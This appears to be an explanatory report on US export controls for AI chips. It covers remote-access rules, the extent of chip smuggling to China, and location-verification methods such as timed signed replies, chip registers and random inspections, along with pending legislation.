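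Providers generally can't tell what a customer's job is doing. Customers run their own software and often encrypt their data, and many large customers rent whole machines on which the provider runs little or no software of its own. Power use and network traffic give clues about whether the chips are training a model or serving users, but they don't identify the model. This makes the recommender exemption hard to police. A Chinese social media company could use its exempt chips to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the provider might have only the company's word that it was just ranking videos.

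Providers also have trouble finding out who owns a customer. A shell company in Singapore can have a local director, a local bank account and genuine registration papers while someone in China makes the decisions. BIS has tried to anticipate this by extending the checks to indirect control, and Katten warns operators about opaque resellers and brokers, which rent computing power to rent it out again. But a provider has no power to search a foreign bank's records. It can ask its customer who the owner is, compare the answer with public registers, and refuse the business if it isn't satisfied.

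In early November, before the rule appeared, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. An operator could follow that instruction and still break the new rule. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 49% Chinese share would be 49,000 chips, about 65 times the threshold.

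### Whether the agency had the authority

Nvidia's 51% figure resembles a test that BIS set out in the introduction to the November rule. The 2023 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now maintains that this phrase has always covered chips for a foreign data centre if a Chinese company remotely uses more than 50% of the data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the 2023 rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

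Operators' lawyers object that this makes earlier business illegal after the fact. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had always existed without anyone noticing. BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 supports the lawyers. BIS can reply that the advice concerned cloud services, while the 2023 rule concerns chip exports, but it didn't draw that distinction publicly while data centres across South-East Asia were taking on many Chinese customers. An operator that relied on the old advice now has to decide whether to report itself, and Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first.

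WilmerHale also questions whether the law allows BIS to regulate remote access itself. The agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it that power, which suggests that it once thought it needed new legislation. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it had not become law by early December 2026. BIS has a stronger legal case for controlling shipments to a data centre, since that is an ordinary control on how a buyer will use American goods. Its claim to authority is weakest over a foreign operator that imports nothing new and only changes its customers.

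### What Congress may add

The AI OVERWATCH Act could settle part of this dispute. Eastland reports that it includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. It would also block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

As introduced in the House, the bill would also have required the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and let Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would normally need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. The notice might be more useful than the power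 to block sales, because lawmakers would learn about a large sale before the chips left.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, but the bill made little further progress until November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, link the renewed push to the controversy over Nvidia and its Singapore customer Megaspeed, which is alleged to have helped supply restricted chips to China. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, together with the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and the Chip Security Act on tracking chips.

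None of the three was law at that point, and the defence bill could still change because negotiators had not yet released its final text. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got Congress to make a late change to that year's defence bill, removing the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips.

A law would be harder to reverse than an agency's rule. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* presents this as the main attraction for supporters, who don't want a president to trade the controls away in negotiations with China. Trump could offer to relax the November rule in exchange for steadier supplies of rare earths, but he would have much less leverage if Congress had fixed the restriction for 18 months.

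### Rules that depend on other countries

The United States claims legal authority over the chips in a Malaysian data centre, but its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't send inspectors there without Malaysia's consent. BIS depends on the Malaysian government for access to the building, the company's accounts and the people who run the data centre.

Singapore has said that it does not enforce American export controls. A data centre operator in Singapore that rents to a Chinese company without an American licence may therefore not be breaking any local law, and the local authorities have no duty to investigate. The United States can still punish the operator by cutting off its supply of chips, but it first has to learn about the rental.

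Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to report their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could check the two figures against each other. With the overheads assumed earlier for smaller operators, a site that draws 10 MW has about 7 MW for hardware, enough for some 7,000 H100s. If it had reported importing only 2,000, officials would have good reason to ask what else was running. But they could not learn from either figure who the customers were, and Malaysia hasn't committed to sharing the reports with Washington.

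Under the November rule, the US Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. Combined with the licence reviews, this gives the five countries a reason to collect better records, though it may also give them a reason to look for chips elsewhere. For now, Huawei makes too few chips to supply China and also replace Nvidia in South-East Asia.

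China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures. Under the decrees it adopted in 2026, an operator could face penalties in China for ending a Chinese customer's contract to comply with the American rule. If it keeps the customer, it risks losing its supply of Nvidia chips. Operators with no other business in China will probably find the choice easy, but it is harder for a cloud company that also has data centres or large suppliers there.

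A more basic objection is that restricting rentals could leave Washington with less control over the compute Chinese companies use. A cloud provider can cut off a tenant within hours, but an H200 chip sold to a Chinese buyer will keep running even if Washington later changes its policy. The provider also has records that American investigators might obtain. If the rule pushes Chinese developers into data centres in China, they will leave fewer such records and Huawei will gain customers. On this view, it makes little sense to license H200 sales to China while restricting rentals of the same chip in Malaysia.

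The case for the restriction is strongest for newer chips. The US government doesn't allow sales of Blackwell chips to China, and Chinese factories can't make anything comparable, so a developer that loses access to them abroad can't move to an equivalent data centre at home. For H200s, a better policy might be to license large rentals only if the provider reports the customer and the amount of compute it uses. BIS could do this under the existing rule, since it decides each application separately.

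## How restricted chips reach China, and how many

Some Chinese companies get restricted chips from smugglers who bring them into China, rather than renting them abroad or waiting for a licence. Published figures for this trade range from about $13 million to the equivalent of $15 billion, mostly because they count different things.

### The usual route

In most cases described in American court records, a company in a third country, often in South-East Asia, buys servers from a manufacturer and declares that it will use them itself. The sale looks lawful to the manufacturer. The company or a broker then sends the servers on to China without an American licence.

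Once export-controlled chips reach China, sellers have little to fear, because selling them there is legal, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out. In 2024, reporters found 70 to 100 distributors offering them. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies behind them.

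Transit countries sometimes intercept shipments. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers declared as electrical components at Kuala Lumpur's airport. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officials linked the servers to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. The servers' origin and destination remain undisclosed. Malaysia has required permits to re-export advanced AI chips since 2025.

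### Super Micro: $2.5 billion and $510 million

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the defendants directed a company in South-East Asia to order servers from Super Micro, and that false documents presented that company as the end user. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and told Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters that it had cooperated with investigators.

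In a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes, prosecutors allege that most of the company's servers went to China. The company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, so the allegation implies that more than $1.25 billion worth went there. News reports have given both $2.5 billion and $510 million as the amount smuggled, but the first figure covers all the servers the company bought in those two years, and the second covers only those that allegedly went to China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025.

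Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. At the same rate, even the smaller figure, $510 million, would buy about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

### A buyer without enough power

The buyer's electricity supply could have served as a warning. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, names the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok. American officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON didn't have the roughly 100 MW of data centre capacity that its servers needed. A rough calculation supports their figure:

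- 80,000 chips × 1,000 watts = 80 MW
- 80 MW × 1.4 for cooling and other overheads = 112 MW

The actual requirement was probably higher, since the newer chips each draw more than 1,000 watts. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a newcomer running 112 MW would have been easy to notice.

Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and that owning servers helps a new company raise money and find data centre space. Companies do order chips before their buildings are ready, but chips lose value as better ones come out, so a genuine buyer has good reason not to leave billions of dollars' worth in storage. A seller could reasonably ask for a lease and a grid connection agreement, and deliver the servers in stages as power became available.

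This check works only for large orders. In October 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China. One shipment in the indictment contained 27 servers worth $7.6 million, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. With eight chips each, those servers would need about 0.3 MW, which almost any data centre could plausibly claim to have spare. A buyer with a real data centre could also install some of its chips and divert the rest.

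### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, quickly became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed servers holding only about 86,000.

Some of the missing 50,000 chips may have been in storage or in transit, so their absence does not prove smuggling. A 2025 letter published by Senator Cotton's office mentions a Malaysian data centre where American officials found chips still in their boxes. Epoch AI's own estimates allow for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 having reached China.

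The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department later took charge of the criminal investigation, but the two departments announced no charges against Megaspeed when they described the case in November 2026. Singapore is separately investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about its servers. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls.

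The most serious allegations go beyond what investigators have said publicly. The Information, a technology news site, reported that a network of companies had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China, and linked Megaspeed to the network. Reuters could not verify this. The number is well above Megaspeed's known imports, so if it is right, much of the hardware must have come through other buyers.

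There is firmer evidence that one rack of 72 Blackwell chips reached Shanghai. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built it, used serial numbers to trace it to a Malaysian customer that received it in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Financing documents link the rack to a facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive. But Gigabyte has not named its customer, so this isn't proof that Megaspeed diverted anything.

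The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's cut-off. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that news of a relationship between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the former Megaspeed executive had drawn attention to the case, and that lawmakers and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had asked why Commerce had not acted. The listing is based on a risk of diversion, not a finding of guilt.

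It's unclear how well Nvidia's own ban worked in the meantime. McGuire has asked whether it covered Megaspeed subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix, and claims that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the partisan site RedState. But the letter from Cotton's office says that Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia that summer. Both could be right if Megaspeed bought from resellers. The government's blacklist does name Speedmatrix.

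### Adding up the known cases

Prosecutions give one measure of the trade. Besides the $510 million in the Super Micro case and the $300 million in the Earthmade case, GZERO Media describes a Texas case involving $160 million of chips and a Taiwanese case involving 74 servers worth about $40 million. Together these come to about $1 billion. This total is a lower bound on the trade only if the courts accept the charges and the shipments arrived.

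C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit, searched trade records for shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong or China. It found 50 such shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, so a server declared as "electrical components" would not be counted. It considers its totals almost certainly too low.

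Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* also cites C4ADS as finding that $4.6 billion of chips were sent to China. This misreads C4ADS, which gives $4.6 billion as the value of everything Megaspeed imported.

Comparing two countries' customs totals can reveal mislabelled shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers would produce such a gap if they mislabelled servers leaving Malaysia and declared them correctly in China, where customs does not enforce American export controls. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as a country recording where a product was made rather than where it was shipped from. Some of the servers may also not have contained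 restricted chips. Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

### Estimating what nobody caught

The largest figures come from models that also estimate undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate starts from public allegations covering 282,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations involving Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of that total, so the estimate depends heavily on two cases that no court has decided.

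Epoch AI then reduced the total for chips that may not have reached China and for inaccurate reports, and scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had detected. Using values near the middle of its ranges gives roughly the following:

- Super Micro: 75% of 141,000 ≈ 106,000
- Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 ≈ 55,000
- All other cases: about 30,000
- Adjusted for inaccurate reports: 191,000 × 80% ≈ 153,000
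- Adjusted for undetected smuggling: 153,000 ÷ 25% ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's full simulation, which draws each value at random from its range, gives a median of 530,000. The detection rate, meaning the share of the trade that investigators and journalists have found, matters most. At a rate of 80%, the last line would be about 190,000, and at 10% it would be about 1.5 million. Nobody knows the real rate. Epoch AI based its choice partly on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

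A second calculation, based on sales inside China, multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use vendors. Its median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, but the assumed sales per vendor range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

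An earlier model by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is similar, at 169,000. Epoch AI took its assumptions about vendors largely from CNAS, so the agreement only modestly supports either estimate.

The table puts the estimates in dollars. For the two models, it uses the Super Micro price of about $31,000 per chip, including the server.

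| What is counted | Period | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments whose records name a restricted chip | 2023–2025 | $13.4 million |
| Amounts alleged in four prosecutions | Mostly 2023–2025 | $1 billion |
| Gap between Chinese and Malaysian server records | 2024–2025 | $3.2 billion |
| CNAS model of all smuggling | 2024 | $4 billion |
| Epoch AI model of all smuggling | To the end of 2025 | $15 billion |

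The first and last rows differ by a factor of about a thousand, but both could be accurate, because a search for honestly labelled shipments will miss nearly everything that a competent smuggler sends. The models include those shipments, but the number they use is a guess. For policy purposes, the prosecutions and the customs gap are enough to show that smuggling is a billion-dollar trade, but the claim that it is worth tens of billions depends on an unknown detection rate.

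### How much of China's compute this explains

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025. Its full range is from about a fifth to more than half.

Smuggled chips make up a smaller share if the total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the compute available to China, including rentals, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that domestic production and legal imports provide about 1.2 million. Subtracting that and the 660,000 smuggled from the 2.8 million leaves about 900,000 for rentals. On this rough division, domestic chips and legal imports provide 43% of the compute, rentals about a third, and smuggling a little under a quarter. Because the rental figure is calculated by subtraction, any errors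 in the other figures affect it too.

Smuggled chips probably make up more of China's training capacity than of its inference capacity. Smugglers mostly bring in H100s, H200s and B200s, whereas many of the legal imports were H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with the export rules. CNAS estimated that smuggling supplied 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024 (with a range of 1 to 40%) and 6% of the inference compute. So a quarter to a third is a reasonable central guess for the smuggled share of training capacity at the end of 2025, though a tenth or a half would also fit the evidence.

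Licensed sales could change these shares quickly. If the 880,000 chips already licensed for Chinese buyers were all H200s and all arrived, they would provide more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

It is also hard to tell from the national total who could train a leading model. One Chinese vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A thousand buyers with 300 chips each together have as much compute as a very large cluster, but they can't easily combine it for a single training run. A large diversion to one or two customers matters much more for frontier training, and $510 million of servers may have been diverted this way.

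### Certificates and inspections

Sellers rely heavily on end-user certificates, in which buyers, who have the most reason to lie, state who will use the hardware and where. Prosecutors say the buyers in the Super Micro and Earthmade cases used false end-user documents. Gigabyte had an agreement barring its Malaysian customer from reselling to restricted destinations.

Still, certificates can give prosecutors a basis for charges, even in Singapore, which doesn't enforce American export controls. Prosecutors there have charged four people and four companies with fraud over allegedly false claims that Singapore firms would be the end users of servers from suppliers including Dell and Super Micro.

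Inspections should catch false certificates, but Nvidia and Super Micro often leave inspections to local sales staff, who have an incentive to keep selling, according to GZERO Media. It also reports that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

Super Micro's compliance team audited its customer's warehouse in August 2025, three months after the alleged $510 million of shipments. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants had filled the site with thousands of non-working replicas and later tried to deceive a Commerce Department inspector with some of them. Counting boxes and reading labels would not expose a replica. Inspectors could have asked to see a random sample of the servers running, but this would show only where those servers were that day.

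C4ADS calls for better checks on end users after a sale and, according to Tom's Hardware, more staff for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has to conduct such checks around the world. Lack of staff doesn't fully explain the delay over Megaspeed, though. Bessent said four agencies had wanted the company blacklisted for months while Commerce held the decision. Before Megaspeed, Commerce had last added anyone to the Entity List in October 2025, the month of the truce with China. More inspectors would have made little difference if the department was holding back for diplomatic reasons.

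The governments involved also have different information. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks. His government controls access to the data centres but apparently doesn't know everyone who should have chips in them, while the US government can demand Nvidia's sales records.

### Nvidia's reply and its new checks

Nvidia says it has followed the law, and no prosecutor has accused it of helping smugglers. It also stopped selling to Megaspeed long before the government blacklisted that company. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Nvidia argues diverted servers often don't last long because they get no official support or software updates. Buyers don't seem very worried about this, since smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch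 AI. At least for the newest chips, these premiums also weaken Nvidia's claim that Huawei's progress has made smuggling unnecessary.

At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies their chips' location and identity. It will also continue its post-shipment checks and hire three compliance and security officers who report directly to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Direct reporting could reduce sales staff's influence over inspections, although Huang is also responsible for sales.

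Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause deliveries of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. This should make smuggling through those countries harder while it lasts, but it also stops deliveries to lawful customers. Smugglers may switch to other countries. C4ADS has already traced shipments through Vietnam and India, which the pause does not cover.

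## Checking where declared chips are

Location verification means checking that chips are where their buyers promised to keep them. Inspectors can visit and count the chips, or a server can send them queries over a network and time the replies. Both methods work only on declared chips, because the checker has to know which chips to check and where they should be.

### Timing a chip's reply

The best-known technical method estimates how far away a chip is from how quickly it answers. It relies on a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip. The manufacturer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to forge them. A check has four steps:

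1. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark records how long the round trip took.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key and converts the time into a maximum distance.

The signature is a form of attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and, in fuller versions, of the software it runs. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance and store it near the landmark.

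No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

No signal travels faster than light, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 150 km. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its full speed, which reduces the figure to about 100 km. The fibre figure is realistic for ordinary internet traffic, but a verifier who suspects cheating should use 150 km, because radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light.

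Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 8 ms. The chip is within 800 km if the signal went through fibre, and within 1,200 km in any case. The nearest part of mainland China is more than 2,000 km away, so the chip can't be there. But it could be anywhere in Peninsular Malaysia. Johor Bahru, just across the strait, is about 20 km from central Singapore, which adds only 0.2 ms to the round trip. Network delays can easily vary by more than that, so the test can't show whether the chip is in Singapore or Johor.

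The 8 ms also include the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 3 ms, only 5 ms remain for travel and the limit falls from 1,200 km to 750 km. The verifier can safely make this correction only if it knows that the chip can't sign in less than 3 ms.

The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under 1 ms to rule out a chip on the Chinese side. Verifiers would therefore want landmarks close to the data centres they check, especially in countries next to China.

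GPS is an unreliable way to check where a chip is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and that a cheat can imitate them.

### Why a chip can look farther away but not nearer

An operator can delay a chip's reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close. The verifier can conclude little from a slow reply, because congestion and indirect routes also delay honest replies. If a chip declared to be in Kuala Lumpur takes 30 ms to answer a landmark there, it could be up to 4,500 km away, as far as Beijing. The verifier should repeat the test and keep the shortest time, since congestion can only add to it.

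With several landmarks, the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one, which narrows the area where it could be. If an operator slows every reply, that area becomes suspiciously large. In an extreme case it covers the whole globe, which AI Frontiers suggests regulators could treat as a sign of tampering.

This reasoning assumes that the private key never leaves the chip. If someone extracted the key, a device near the landmark could answer in the chip's place, wherever the chip was. Scher and Thiergart say that protecting the key is the main security issue for this kind of check. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the processor die, where it is very small and difficult to remove.

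Extracting a chip's key would require highly specialised tools, which should stop most smugglers but perhaps not a government with a good chip laboratory. If every chip has its own key, an attacker has to repeat the work for each one. A design flaw that exposed many keys at once would be much more serious.

Relaying messages through another computer doesn't by itself make a distant chip look close, because the signal still has to travel to the chip and back. But a relay can hide the chip's network address, so a verifier shouldn't rely on the address as evidence of location.

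### The H100 demonstration and the likely cost

Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, with landmarks running on Google's ordinary cloud service, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. This suggests that a verifier could rent landmarks instead of building them. AI Frontiers mentions research indicating good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500 landmarks, but neither source gives a measured error in kilometres. A more demanding test would involve placing many chips at known sites, letting an independent team try to cheat, and publishing how often the system raised false alarms or missed a chip that had moved.

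The likely cost is small. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Transformer cites IAPS research that puts the cost of updating the firmware, the low-level software built into a device, at perhaps less than $1 million. Even the highest figure is a small fraction of the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case. These estimates don't include the cost of investigating suspicious results, which could easily be larger.

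### When a chip doesn't answer

A fast, valid reply shows where a chip was at one moment. A chip that replies from Singapore once a year could have spent months running in China between replies. Daily replies from Singapore would rule out even a week there.

A missing reply is much harder to interpret than a signed one. The chip may be broken, in storage, switched off for maintenance or behind a firewall that blocks outside messages. Some older chips may be unable to give a signed reply. The chip may also have been diverted to China, where its new owner keeps it offline. A diverted cluster can train a model without an internet connection once the data and software are in place.

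How much silence means depends on how common diversion is. Suppose an exporter has 10,000 chips abroad, smugglers have diverted 1% of them, and 2% of the rest are silent in a given week for innocent reasons:

- diverted and silent: 100 chips
- innocent and silent: 9,900 × 2% = 198 chips
- share of silent chips that smugglers diverted: 100 ÷ 298 ≈ 34%

If smugglers had diverted only 0.1% of the chips, about 5% of the silent ones would be diverted chips. Silence alone is therefore poor proof of smuggling, but it narrows the search from 10,000 chips to 298. The longer a chip stays silent, the more likely it is to have been diverted. If three-quarters of the silent chips that were not diverted respond again within a month, two-thirds of those still silent are diverted.

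A seller or regulator could also require owners to account for a chip that doesn't respond within, say, 30 days of being asked, and refuse to supply more chips to those who don't. It then wouldn't need to prove where the missing chip went. Honest owners would have extra paperwork whenever their equipment or network failed.

### Registers and random inventories

A chip register lists each chip's serial number, owner and approved location. To maintain a chain of custody, a seller reports each transfer and remains responsible for the chip until the buyer confirms it has arrived, so every chip has one accountable holder. A register needs no new technology and works for older chips. It would also have to record chips that are lawfully in China, such as licensed H200s, so that a reply from China didn't automatically raise an alarm.

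Serial numbers helped Gigabyte trace the rack in Shanghai, but only after somebody had found it. A register entry shows who has to explain a missing chip, but not whether a chip is missing.

Scher and Thiergart propose first establishing where the chips are, either through owners' reports and inspections or by monitoring the factories. Cameras, or checks built into the chips, would then confirm that the chips stayed there. Inspections could begin immediately but, unlike remote checks, they need physical access to data centres.

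Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and an inspector picks one at random, it is present with probability 1 − f. The chance that n randomly chosen chips are all present is (1 − f)^n, so:

chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, checking 100 gives a 63% chance of noticing, and checking 300 gives a 95% chance. The table shows how the required number grows as the missing share shrinks.

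| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 50% chance of noticing | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the site. A sample of 300 works about as well for 29,000 chips as for a million. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days at the 40% use assumed earlier. A sample large enough for a financial audit could therefore miss enough chips for a very large training run.

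The formula also assumes that each check is independent. At eight H100s to a server, 300 chips might come from only 38 servers. If whole servers are missing, the chance of noticing a 1% loss falls from 95% to 1 − 0.99^38, or about 32%. Inspectors should choose 300 different servers and check at least one chip in each.

Inspectors also have to recognise fakes, like the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case. If an inspector overlooks half of all replicas, checking 300 chips catches a 1% loss only 78% of the time. Having each chosen chip sign a random number on the spot would solve most of this problem, because a replica doesn't have the real chip's key. This combines both methods, since the inspector sees the chip and the signature identifies it.

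Inspectors have to choose the chips themselves and give little warning, or the operator can prepare for the visit. If one owner has several sites, inspectors also need to visit them at the same time or record each chip's signature, so that they don't count the same chips twice.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification under American export law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

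In June 2026, the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a further version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would let the Commerce Department choose among four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations by an American company, or another organisation that Commerce trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
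- timed checks against a trusted landmark server
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

"Attestation" here means a company's formal statement, not a chip's cryptographic signature. American companies could use this option only if they kept continuous and secure control of the chips. The text also allows requirements to vary by region and by company. An American cloud company that owns its data centre in Malaysia might therefore never have to install location software, while Commerce could require it of a local competitor.

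Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the March text with the original bill and found that most of the deadlines had doubled. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted passages support the comparison. The June version weakened the duty to report suspicious chips as well:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
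| Reports to BIS of failed checks and tampering | Required, within 180 days | Required, within 1 year | Optional |
| Study of better mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| Adoption of better mechanisms | Required | Optional | Optional |

The March text would have required companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism still couldn't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had stayed out of a restricted destination. The change to reporting is important because a company without that duty could learn that a thousand chips had stopped responding and not tell the government.

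Commerce could act before the deadlines. If the bill became law in December 2026 and Commerce used all the time available, the first mechanisms would arrive in December 2027 and any improved ones around the end of 2030. Chips often stay useful for several years, so many of those exported in the meantime would still be running. The June text applies when a company exports or transfers a chip, so a chip already abroad would not need a mechanism as long as it stayed where it was.

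Rehman also objects that the bill calls for periodic inspections, not random ones. Commerce could still make them random, since "periodic" doesn't require a fixed date, but the bill doesn't oblige it to. The bill also allows Commerce to keep a record of every covered chip's location and end user, but doesn't require it. Rehman argues that this record should be mandatory because it could later help verify a treaty. The record would be hard to reconstruct years later, after resellers had closed and companies had discarded their files.

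The June text provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. It also doesn't direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. But the text doesn't ban companies from building kill switches, and it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers in place.

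Commerce could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and other conditions held. One was that Commerce's existing powers hadn't dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

The bill's final wording was still unknown in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites people familiar with the talks as saying that it had changed very little. Senator Elizabeth Warren summarised its aim as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The June version is less strict than her summary, because Commerce could rely on audits and company statements without tagging anything.

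### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has its own location software, now called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 mainly to help data centre operators manage their equipment. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data about the chips' health, use and location to an Nvidia service. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the software estimates location by combining data from the chips with measurements of network delay.

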